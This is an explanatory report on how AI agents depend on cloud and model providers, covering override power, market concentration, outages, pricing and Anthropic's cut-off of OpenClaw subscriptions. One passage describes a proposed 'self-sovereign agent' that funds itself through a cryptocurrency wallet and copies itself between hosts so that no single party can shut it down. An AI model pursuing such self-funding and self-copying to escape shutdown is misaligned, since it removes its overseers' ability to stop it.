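# How AI agents depend on cloud providers, and what providers can do to them

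## What does an AI agent run on, and who can switch it off?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can take a request such as "fix this bug" or "book this trip" and work through dozens of steps before it reports back. Definitions differ from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, uses a working definition that includes a system if it can do most of a task on its own, pursue a broad objective through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, make changes on a computer as well as describe them, and handle vague requests across different kinds of task.

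An agent's parts rarely sit in one place or belong to one owner, and two kinds of company supply most of them. Cloud providers rent out computers, storage and networking over the internet. The largest, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Model providers, such as OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), sell access to AI models running on machines they own or rent. In this report, "provider" alone means either kind.

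AI agents have become heavy users of the cloud, and they stop working when their cloud accounts are shut off. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told Furrier (2026) in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* that "agents are frankly the super users of the cloud today." AWS was launching a range of services for agents that week, so the remark was also a sales pitch. A human analyst sends a query, reads the result and thinks about the next one, whereas an agent can split the same job into hundreds or thousands of queries, run them all at once and need new computers within milliseconds.

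### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, explains how the company's coding agent Codex, whose code is public, works. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, the page that introduces the project to newcomers. The request goes first to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In the command-line version of Codex, the harness runs on the user's computer. It combines the request with standing instructions, a list of tools and a note of the folder it is working in, then sends everything over the internet to OpenAI's server, with a code showing that the account may use the service.

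The server breaks the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes and that providers bill for. It then runs the trained model to produce output, which is called inference. The output is either a final message to the user or a tool call, a short piece of text that names a command. Here the first tool call might be a command to print the current README. The harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the bundle and sends the whole bundle back to the server. This repeats until the model produces a final message instead of a tool call. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

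Codex includes everything the server needs in each request, so that the server does not have to store the previous one. The account must therefore have permission at each step. OpenAI could stop the agent by refusing its next request, without access to the user's computer.

The company could also change the agent without stopping it. Each piece of text in a request has a rank. The highest rank is "system", and OpenAI's server supplies the system message. If the company added a sentence to that message, the agent would receive it at its next step. One party's practical ability to stop or change a running agent without anyone else's consent is called override power.

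### What the owner of each layer can do

For a closed model, whose parameters are kept private by its maker, the model provider usually controls inference. Anthropic's documentation lists the error codes an agent can get when a request fails: 403 means its key has no permission for the resource, 429 that the account has hit a rate limit, and 529 that the service is temporarily overloaded. Rate limits are the ordinary form of throttling, which slows or caps an agent's use of a service without ending it. Some limits pass quickly, but an organisation that reaches its tier's monthly spending cap gets a 429 reply with no retry time, and according to Anthropic, further requests keep failing until access resumes. A refusal takes effect with the next request, so it affects a busy agent almost at once. A price rise takes longer to have an effect, because the agent keeps running and its owner has to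 notice the bill.

When an agent loses inference, its files are intact, its harness still runs, and a command already under way will normally finish, but nothing chooses the next one. Some harnesses can then switch to another model. OpenClaw, an open-source harness, can switch between models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others when one fails. Switching may be harder than it seems, because developers fit their instructions and tests to how one model behaves. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found closed models in 17 of the 20 agents it studied in detail, and reported that even a newer model can break a working agent, so teams have to keep the old model running alongside the new one.

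The harness needs a computer that stays on. A consumer laptop is enough if the model runs elsewhere (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026, *Signals in the Noise*). For anything larger, cloud hosting has become the dominant arrangement, according to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025). The cloud provider then controls everything underneath the agent: the host machine's operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, the network connection, the disks and the scheduler that gives each program its turn on the processor. According to the same paper, a hostile operator with this control could, among other things, read or alter the agent's unprotected memory, delay its turn on the processor and forge messages to it.

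Bodea and colleagues' remedy relies on trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. These protect secrets and prevent tampering, but they don't stop a cloud provider from shutting the agent down. Bodea and colleagues exclude denial of service from the attacks that their system resists.

AWS sells spare capacity at steep discounts as Spot Instances and takes it back when it needs it. *Spot Instance interruption notices* says AWS gives a warning two minutes before it stops or terminates such a machine, but no advance warning if the customer has chosen hibernation, because hibernation begins immediately. Ordinary machines cost more, and AWS does not reclaim them in this way. *Taking Advantage of Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Interruption Notices* describes reclaiming as the only difference between the two. The main risk on an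 ordinary machine is suspension, in which the provider blocks an account and everything running under it. Grounds include unpaid bills and breaches of the acceptable use policy, the part of the contract that lists forbidden uses.

How much data a suspension destroys depends on where the agent's data is stored. An agent that works for days needs its settings, its notes and a record of what it has done. Vultr's *How to deploy OpenClaw autonomous AI agent platform*, a guide from a smaller cloud provider, has the user install the harness on a rented server, with the configuration, credentials, session data and memory files in one folder. If the provider blocks that server, the user loses access to both the harness and these files. If the provider deletes the disk, the files are lost unless the user has a copy elsewhere.

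Storing the files locally solves only part of this problem. When a Codex conversation grows too long for the model, OpenAI's server replaces it with a shorter version that includes an encrypted block, which Bolin describes as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation. The block is stored with the user's own data, but another company's model could not use it.

Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that let an agent use a service, and whoever issues one can revoke it. The next request made with a revoked Anthropic key gets a 401 error. The company that hosts the agent's email or code repository can also revoke its access, which can block part of a task and leave the rest alone. A new AWS service gives each agent its own verifiable identity and logs what it does, according to the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃*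 (2026). With separate identities, a customer or AWS could in principle cut off one agent instead of suspending all of them.

An agent running at home uses an internet company's network connection, and one running on a rented machine uses the cloud provider's. An agent with a hosted model sends a request to a known address at every reasoning step. Bollinger and colleagues consider using this traffic to detect agents, but warn that it looks much like the traffic of ordinary developers. If a network operator blocked those addresses, the agent would be interrupted at its next reasoning step. The operator would not have to distinguish agents from developers to do this, but it would cut off the developers too.

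The last requirement is money. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could produce more than 5 million output tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. That leaves out the text the model reads, which in a loop like that of Codex grows with every step. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the full running cost as a sum:

C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

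An agent's running costs include inference, outside tools, computers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Today a human sponsor normally supplies the accounts and payment method, and a card that stops working can stop the agent. Anthropic's servers, for example, return code 402 when there is a billing problem. Qu and colleagues also consider agents that earn their own income and hold it in a cryptocurrency wallet, which no bank can freeze. If such an agent depends on one host, switching off that host still disables it, however much money it has. Only an agent that could also copy itself from host to host would come close to what they call a self-sovereign agent, one that pays for its own operation and that no single party can easily shut down.

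### Three set-ups compared

Who can switch off an agent depends largely on whether its user can get a copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run. The table compares a closed model with an open-weight model in two places.

| Set-up | Who owns the harness's machine | Who controls inference | Who holds override power, besides the user | What the user has left after a cut-off |
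|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness on a rented machine, closed model | Cloud provider | Model provider | Cloud provider and model provider, each on its own | Machine and files if the model provider acts; only outside copies if the cloud provider acts |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | Cloud provider | User, on the cloud provider's chips | Cloud provider | The model and any outside copies of the files, ready for another host |
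| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | User | User | No provider | Does not arise |

In the first set-up, the cloud provider and the model provider can each stop the agent on their own. If the model provider rents its machines, its own cloud provider may be able to stop the agent too. The second set-up has no model provider, as long as the user runs the model. The cloud provider can still stop the agent, but the user can start the same model again with a competitor if one has spare chips. A user who instead buys inference on an open-weight model from a company that hosts it depends on a model provider again, though one that is easier to replace.

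Bollinger and colleagues find that when an agent runs on the user's own machine, there is no billing relationship and no third party that can see what the agent is doing. The user has to accept a weaker model or buy expensive hardware. Although the program itself can run independently, an agent that has to send email or search the web still needs a connection and the consent of whoever runs those services.

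Many agents fit none of the three rows exactly. Anthropic's Claude Code runs its harness on the user's computer but relies on a model run by Anthropic for the reasoning, so the model provider is the only provider with override power. Other agents are built into business software, and the customer may have no contract with the model provider. Breeze, the agent builder of the marketing software company HubSpot, supports only OpenAI's models, so a dispute between HubSpot and OpenAI could stop agents belonging to firms that had no part in it.

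The user's ability to stop an agent is less certain than the table suggests. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. Four agents that act on their own, including Breeze, had no documented stop control. Some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones, so the provider can sometimes stop agents more selectively than the customer can.

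### Companies that are both

Cloud providers and model providers are different kinds of business, but one company can be both. Google rents out computers and sells access to its Gemini models. Amazon moved further in this direction in December 2026, when AWS introduced an open-weight model called Ergo and new chips for running agents (Hof, 2026, *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers*). AWS also resells other companies' models through a service called Bedrock, and the Japanese trade publication クラウド Watch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber would join them (*AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表*, 2026).

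An agent may get its model through a cloud provider that resells the model but did not make it. Customers who use Anthropic's platform through AWS resolve billing problems in Amazon's marketplace, and according to Anthropic's documentation, a rejected key may be due to a fault in their AWS credentials. If these customers lose their AWS account, they can also lose access to the model, even if Anthropic has no complaint against them.

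Model providers have started to host more of the agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service in which the company runs the harness as well as the model, keeps the log of everything the agent has done, and stores the passwords for outside tools in a vault that the harness cannot open. This design lets a new harness read the log and carry on from the last event if the old one crashes, and it keeps the passwords out of reach of an attacker who tricks the model into running hostile code. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the user's share of the work as defining the task, the tools and the guardrails. An agent built this way is easier to run than one on a rented server, but a single suspension by the model provider would take away its model, its harness and its access to its own records.

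Amazon's control over Ergo depends on where the model runs. Anyone can download it and run it on machines outside AWS, where Amazon cannot stop it. A customer who runs it on AWS gets the machine, the model and, with the new identity service, the agent's credentials all from Amazon.

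## How concentrated is the computing power that agents use?

A cut-off is a nuisance if the agent's owner can move to another provider within hours, but it ends the agent if no other provider will do. How easily an owner can move depends on how many companies rent out suitable machines or sell suitable models, and on how much the move costs. No public statistic covers agents alone. The nearest substitutes are figures on customer spending on cloud services and on who owns the world's AI chips.

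### Cloud market shares

AWS, Microsoft and Google received about 61% of the $168 billion that organisations spent on cloud infrastructure services in the third quarter of 2026, according to estimates by the market research firm Synergy Research Group, reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Total spending was 55% higher than a year earlier. The estimates cover rented computers and storage, the software platforms that run on them, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer.

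Economists often condense such shares into the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring the market shares gives large companies extra weight, so one company with 20% adds 400 points, while four companies with 5% each add 100 in total.

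| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | 2026 share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 13% | 16% | 256 |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% | 16 |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | 16 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | – | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | – | 2% each | 12 |
| Twelve others, including OpenAI | – | about 1% each | 12 |
| Sum | | about 90% | 1,358 |

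The remaining tenth of the market is held by companies with less than 1% each, which together add at most 10 points, so the index is about 1,360. A market split equally among seven companies would have a slightly higher index. Under the US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. The three largest companies contribute 1,293 points, down from 1,410 a year earlier, mainly because AWS lost share while Google gained it.

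Many customers have a narrower choice of providers than the worldwide index suggests. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in a cloud services inquiry completed in July 2025 that AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on rented infrastructure, with Google a distant third. Even if AWS and Microsoft had only 30% each, they would bring the UK index to 1,800 before counting any other provider.

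The index also treats Anthropic as an independent competitor, although it rents most of its machines from companies higher in the table. If AWS's share included Anthropic's 2%, the index would rise by 104 points. Synergy's spending total combines agents with websites, payroll systems and film archives, and does not report any of them separately.

### Chip ownership

Running a large model requires specialised AI chips, and a few companies own most of them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the largest share, around 25% of all the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's capacity comes from TPUs, chips it designs itself.

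Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiplies this by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Chips with the same top speed can still perform differently on the same job.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud provider that owns them, not the customer that uses them. This is a suitable way to measure override power, because the owner of a machine can stop what runs on it. But the 71% figure includes Meta, which has no cloud division, and both Google and Meta use many of their chips to rank advertisements and recommend content. The figures also leave out the ordinary processors that most harnesses run on.

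Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The uncertainty ranges are wide, with Google DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI split its capacity roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, and agents account for an unknown share of the inference.

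### Where customers can buy the leading models

Until April 2026, developers had to go through Microsoft Azure for most OpenAI services. Microsoft and OpenAI then revised their partnership, and a day later OpenAI and Amazon announced that AWS would also sell OpenAI's models (Axios, *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*, 2026). AWS began with a limited preview. By July it offered the GPT-5.6 models to all customers, and it added GPT-6 Astra on 8 September (Amazon, 2026).

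On 21 October OpenAI confirmed that its models and Codex were coming to Google Cloud, the last of the three hyperscalers to get OpenAI's models. The three offered them on different terms. Google's preview was by invitation only, and approved customers could use it for development and internal testing but not for live products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Fried wrote in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (2026) that general availability was due within weeks.

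Anthropic also sells its models through all three cloud marketplaces. They supplied 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

When a model is sold on more clouds, each cloud provider has less control over access to it, because a customer who loses access to one cloud can buy the same model on another. Wider distribution can also make more of a customer's agents depend on one account. A firm that buys both Claude and GPT through AWS can switch models when one fails, but it loses both if AWS suspends its account.

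### Investments and spending commitments

Model providers have committed themselves to cloud providers for years ahead. Anthropic disclosed its minimum payments to the three hyperscalers in its IPO filing, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms.

| Cloud provider | Minimum spending | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference |
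| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference, and can cancel only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only over a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion. Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

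Cloud providers also invest in the AI developers that buy computing power from them. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026, EconoTimes reported. In April, Amazon valued its stake at about $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic's valuation has since more than doubled. Amazon has also promised OpenAI $50 billion, $35 billion of it subject to conditions, and Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, according to cloudmagazin (2026). Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts.

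These ties make a sudden cut-off of a large model provider unlikely. Anthropic's minimum payments equal about 19% of the orders on AWS's books, and Amazon would damage its own investment by cutting Anthropic off. Anthropic warned its investors about a slower threat from the hyperscalers, which compete with it and need chips for their own AI products. They could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to the prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). They might also learn enough about Anthropic's operations to inform their own strategies.

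Owners of ordinary agents are freer to leave a provider than Anthropic is. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), but few of them are large enough for their departure to matter much to a provider.

### What makes leaving costly

The CMA found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider in a year. This figure alone does not prove that customers are trapped, since satisfied customers stay too, but the CMA also identified obstacles to switching.

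Cloud providers can charge customers for transferring data out. AWS's standard US price in 2025 started at 9 cents per gigabyte and fell with volume. The 5 million output tokens that Bollinger and colleagues expect from a highly active agent in a day come to roughly 20 megabytes, which would cost less than a fifth of a cent to move. The data that the agent works on can be far larger, and moving 100 terabytes at those prices would cost about $7,800.

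Since 2024, all three hyperscalers have offered to waive the fee for moving data out when a customer leaves entirely. A company that uses two clouds at once still pays each time an agent on one cloud pulls data from the other. The CMA concluded that these fees harm competition.

Large customers often commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud provider in return for a discount. The CMA investigated these agreements and did not find that they harmed competition, but they do influence where customers buy models for their agents. Amazon and Google both let customers count purchases of OpenAI's models towards existing commitments. A company with $1 million left to spend under its AWS commitment can use it for inference there, whereas buying the same inference directly from OpenAI would be additional spending.

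Agent tools are a newer way for customers to become tied to a cloud provider. Amazon's Bedrock Managed Agents combines OpenAI's harness with memory that lasts between sessions, an identity for each agent and a log of its actions, and runs all inference on AWS. A customer who leaves has to rebuild those parts or find equivalents. Amazon's other agent platform, AgentCore, works with any model and any harness framework, which makes changing models easier, but a customer who depends on it would still have to replace it to change clouds.

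The CMA found that customers have to rework software and retrain engineers before they can switch clouds, because features and interfaces differ between providers. Its inquiry ended before the strongest coding agents appeared, and coding agents may have made the rework cheaper since then.

The CMA also found that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns above their cost of capital for several years, which would be hard to sustain if customers could easily switch providers. It recommended a further investigation that could lead to binding rules for both companies.

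### The AWS outage of October 2025

Dependence is easiest to see when a provider fails by accident. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault began in AWS's data centres in northern Virginia. AWS later published a detailed account of the cause.

The failure started with DynamoDB, a database that customers and many of AWS's own services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book. One AWS program made lists of working addresses, and three copies of a second program applied them. One copy fell far behind while applying an old list. Another copy applied a newer list and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with the old one, which the clean-up deleted moments later. This left DynamoDB's DNS entry empty, and the software could not repair it on its own.

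Engineers restored the addresses in just under three hours, but the disruption lasted about 15 hours in all. The system that starts new virtual machines, which depended on DynamoDB, had lost track of many of its physical servers and became overloaded while catching up.

Machines that were already running mostly stayed up, so an agent's harness could keep running on its rented server while its database was unreachable. An agent that needed new machines for a burst of work could not get them. AWS customers in other regions were not fully protected, because some worldwide functions, including changes to access permissions, depended on Virginia.

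The AI search service Perplexity went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, publicly blamed AWS. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and the messaging service Signal also failed for many users. These companies' users lost service even though no one had suspended the companies' accounts, unlike the hosting company Railway, which was wrongly suspended.

Some supposedly decentralised services failed too. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask reads the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger kept on many independent computers, through a service called Infura. When Infura had problems during the outage, some MetaMask users saw a balance of zero, although their money was safe and Ethereum kept running. An agent with its funds in such a wallet might have been unable to see or spend them until Infura recovered.

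### How much a second provider helps

Suppose an agent needs five things at once: a machine for its harness, storage, inference, a network connection and an outside service such as email. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that all five are working is

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

The agent is then available 99.5% of the time and down for about 44 hours a year, although each part alone is down for less than 9. Spreading the parts over five companies does not in itself help, because the agent still stops when any one part fails. If all five parts ran on one cloud and always failed together, the agent would be down for only about 9 hours a year, but it would have nothing to fall back on during that time.

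A spare helps more, because two independent model providers, each available 99.9% of the time, would both be down for only about 32 seconds a year. But a second model provider doesn't protect against failures in the other four parts, so adding only that spare reduces the agent's expected downtime from 44 hours a year to 35.

Real providers also share causes of failure. If *u* is the fraction of time that each provider is down and *β* is the share of that downtime that strikes both at once, the pair is down for approximately

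βu + ((1 − β)u)²

If two providers are each down 0.1% of the time (*u* = 0.001) and 10% of that downtime comes from failures they share (*β* = 10%), both are down at once for about 53 minutes a year, compared with 32 seconds if their failures were independent. Shared failures account for almost all of the 53 minutes. The 10% is an illustration, and the true figure for any pair of providers is hard to know in advance because customers rarely see what their providers depend on.

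On 18 November 2025, a failure at the network company Cloudflare disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours, so a person who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. Two model providers that rent from the same cloud provider could also fail together, and so could two sellers of the same model if both pass requests to the same servers.

### Evidence of a more open market

The hyperscalers' combined share of cloud spending has stopped rising. It rose from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), but fell back to about 61% in the third quarter of 2026. The market doubled in eight quarters, so smaller companies could grow quickly without taking customers from the largest. Quarterly revenue at CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in two years,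 according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

SpaceX has also become a large supplier of computing. It rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, and its agreements with Anthropic are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, Forlini reported. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is close to that amount but covers a much longer period.

Large model providers also spread their work across suppliers. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns jobs to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips across several clouds, partly to depend less on any one supplier. It has also begun leasing data centres that partners will run for it, at a rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Few agent owners could pay for anything similar. According to the CMA, customers who use several clouds commonly keep separate systems on each, so the second cloud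 is not a backup for the first.

Smaller customers benefit more directly from competition among model providers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that can do many of the same jobs, and they often sell them through the same marketplaces. An agent's owner can switch quickly if the agent already works with another company's model and that company has spare capacity.

The chip figures give less support to the idea that the market is opening up, since the five largest owners' share rose by eight percentage points in under two years. But those figures end in 2025, before much of SpaceX's expansion in renting out computing power. Some of the newer clouds may not last. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of them would find profitability "a huge challenge" and that he expected consolidation. An agent owner who chooses a small cloud to avoid depending on a large one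 therefore takes the risk that the small one fails or a larger company buys it.

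## How do prices and usage limits shape what agents can do?

A provider can change what an agent does without cutting it off. A higher price or a lower limit can lead the agent's owner to run it less often, give it a weaker model or shut it down. Contracts give subscribers little protection against such changes. Anthropic, for example, states alongside its plans that it can change the plans and their prices at its discretion.

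### How providers charge and ration

Model providers sell access in two main ways. With metered billing, the customer pays for every token. OpenAI calculates the charge like this:

charge = I × p_I + H × p_H + O × p_O

Here I is new input, H is cached input and O is output, all in millions of tokens, and each p is a price per million tokens. Cached input is text that the provider processed for a recent request and kept in a prepared form, so it charges less to read it again. This discount matters a great deal to agents because a loop like Codex's resends the whole conversation at every step.

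A flat subscription gives the customer a usage allowance for a fixed monthly fee. Claude's individual plans cost $20 (Pro), $100 (Max) and $200 (Ultra) a month, according to a guide that IntuitionLabs (2025) updated in December 2026. Pro and Max each have a five-hour allowance and a weekly one. Ultra has ten times Pro's weekly allowance and, for verified accounts, no five-hour limit. *Claude Code Usage Limits* (Dubey, 2026) explains that all of a subscriber's agents draw on the same allowance. Dubey's web agency runs several agents at once across more than a hundred code repositories. It reserves the strongest model for work that needs it, so that the agents do not run out of allowance by two in the afternoon.

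Providers have several ways to ration use on top of the basic price:

| Instrument | How it works | Effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Usage allowance | Caps total use over five hours or a week | Stops until the period ends, unless the owner pays for more |
| Rate limit | Caps requests or tokens per minute | Slows down and has to retry |
| Machine quota | Caps the processors one cloud account can run at once | Cannot start another machine |
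| Priority tier | Charges more for fast service and less for work that can wait | Does the same work at a different price |
| Peak-hour limit | Uses up the allowance faster at busy times | Gets less done during those hours |

OpenAI charges double its standard price for Fast mode and half the standard price for work that can wait. Anthropic's *Pricing* also lists a 50% discount on requests that customers submit in batches. An agent that compiles reports overnight can use these discounts, but one that talks to customers can't because it has to reply right away.

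In March 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run down faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, but left their weekly allowances unchanged. After days of complaints, an Anthropic employee explained the change on X and estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. Pro subscribers were the most affected, and only about 2% of those on the largest plan would notice a difference. Anthropic had also tried to reward off-peak use by doubling the five-hour allowance outside those hours for two weeks that month, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). An agent can often shift its work to the night more easily than a person with office hours can.

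### Why constant use breaks a flat price

Flat plans make money only if most subscribers use a small part of what they pay for, as Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* points out. Suppose a plan costs P a month, an ordinary subscriber costs the provider c, and a subscriber with an agent that never stops costs C. If f is the share of subscribers with such agents, the provider breaks even when

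(1 − f)c + fC = P, or f = (P − c) / (C − c)

If a provider charges $20 for a plan that costs it $10 to serve an ordinary subscriber and $500 to serve one who runs an agent, it starts losing money once about 2% of subscribers run such agents. These costs are invented, but whenever the gap between the two groups is large, a small share of agent owners is enough to cause a loss. Ordinary subscribers cost less to serve because they have to sleep and read the answers, while an agent can send requests for all 168 hours of the week.

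Estimates of the gap between subscription prices and the value of the tokens agents used vary widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) says one OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens at list prices, but names no source. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports a measured $25 to $50 a day for its analyst, a self-described demanding user. Even the lower estimate comes to $750 to $1,500 a month, on a plan that cost $100 or $200. List prices include the provider's profit, so the cost to Anthropic was lower.

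Metered billing shifts the financial risk of heavy use from the provider to the customer, who pays for every hour the agent runs and every mistake it repeats.

### Anthropic and OpenClaw

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as Clawdbot, then renamed it after Anthropic objected that the name sounded too much like Claude. OpenClaw is a harness that gives a model lasting memory and lets its owner reach it through messaging apps. Many owners left it running day and night on a Claude subscription. In February 2026 Steinberger joined OpenAI, which promised to support OpenClaw as an open-source project under a foundation.

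Anthropic had already begun to restrict outside harnesses. On 9 January its servers started rejecting some tools that logged in with a Claude subscription, and the coding harness OpenCode stopped working without warning, according to Kilo's *The Subsidy Was Never About You* (2026). Kilo, which makes a competing coding tool, adds that Anthropic wrote the ban into its terms on 19 February. OpenClaw kept working for a few more weeks.

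Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced on X late on Friday 3 April that subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw, according to Axios's *The AI agent buffet is closed*. The Next Web reported that the change took effect less than a day later, on 4 April, though The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) gave the date as 5 April. Before the announcement, Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change and had won a one-week delay.

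OpenClaw could still use Claude, but its owners had to buy "extra usage" on top of their subscription or pay for tokens through Anthropic's application programming interface (API), its metered service for developers. Cherny gave capacity as the reason, writing that "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools."

Anthropic softened the change with discounts of up to 30% on extra usage bought in advance, full refunds by email, and a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription. The credit was $20 for Pro and $100 or $200 for the two Max plans at the time. Subscribers had to claim it by 17 April and spend it within 90 days, according to Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026), which described the credit as a celebration of the company's new usage bundles.

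The credit did not last long for heavy users. Some reported costs 10 to 50 times higher than before, according to The Next Web. The Forrester analyst faced an increase of roughly 4 to 15 times, depending on the plan. The analyst kept the assistant running but redirected its requests to Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, so a different model now determined its actions. This cut the cost to about a twentieth, or $1.25 to $2.50 a day. The analyst kept the Claude subscription for serious coding.

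### Capacity or self-preference?

Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular OpenClaw features into its own closed harness and then locking out open source. The subscription still covered Claude Code, so a developer could run it for hours at no extra charge, while OpenClaw users paid per token for the same work. Competition lawyers call it self-preferencing when a company sells a service that its rivals need and gives its own product better terms.

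Steinberger worked for OpenAI and so had an interest in the dispute. If Kilo's timeline is right, Anthropic started blocking outside harnesses five weeks before Steinberger announced the move to OpenAI, which counts against some observers' suspicion that Anthropic was punishing a rival's project.

There is good evidence that capacity was short. The peak-hour limit had come only days before. Anthropic says that in May it rented an entire data centre from SpaceX, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and that on the day it announced the deal it removed the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code, doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and raised API limits for its Opus models. If Anthropic had only wanted to get more money from its customers, it would have had no reason to loosen these limits.

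Anthropic also made the technical argument that two harnesses can do the same job at very different cost to the provider. If a harness changes the beginning of its prompt between requests, the server cannot reuse its cached work and has to process the whole text again. Cherny contributed code to OpenClaw that improved its use of the cache, which lowered bills for people who moved to the API. The Decoder described the contribution as a gesture of support for open source.

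But a shortage of capacity does not fully explain why Anthropic excluded outside harnesses from its subscriptions and not its own. Subscriptions already had five-hour and weekly allowances, and Anthropic could have counted tokens from any harness against them at a rate that reflected their cost. But it had probably set those allowances assuming that few people would use them up. Lowering them for everyone would have angered ordinary subscribers, while excluding outside harnesses removed many of the heaviest users. Cherny said that the company put customers of "our products and API" first.

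Later changes also favoured Anthropic's own tools. From May to August the company raised weekly limits by 50%, but only in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). In October it offered Duet, an agent that checks a subscriber's connected accounts every few hours, drafts replies and continues unfinished work. Many people used OpenClaw for similar work, and Duet runs on the ordinary plan allowance, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Duet's Background Checks Draw on Subscribers' Plan Limits* (2026). Anthropic controls how often Duet runs, though, which it could not do with OpenClaw.

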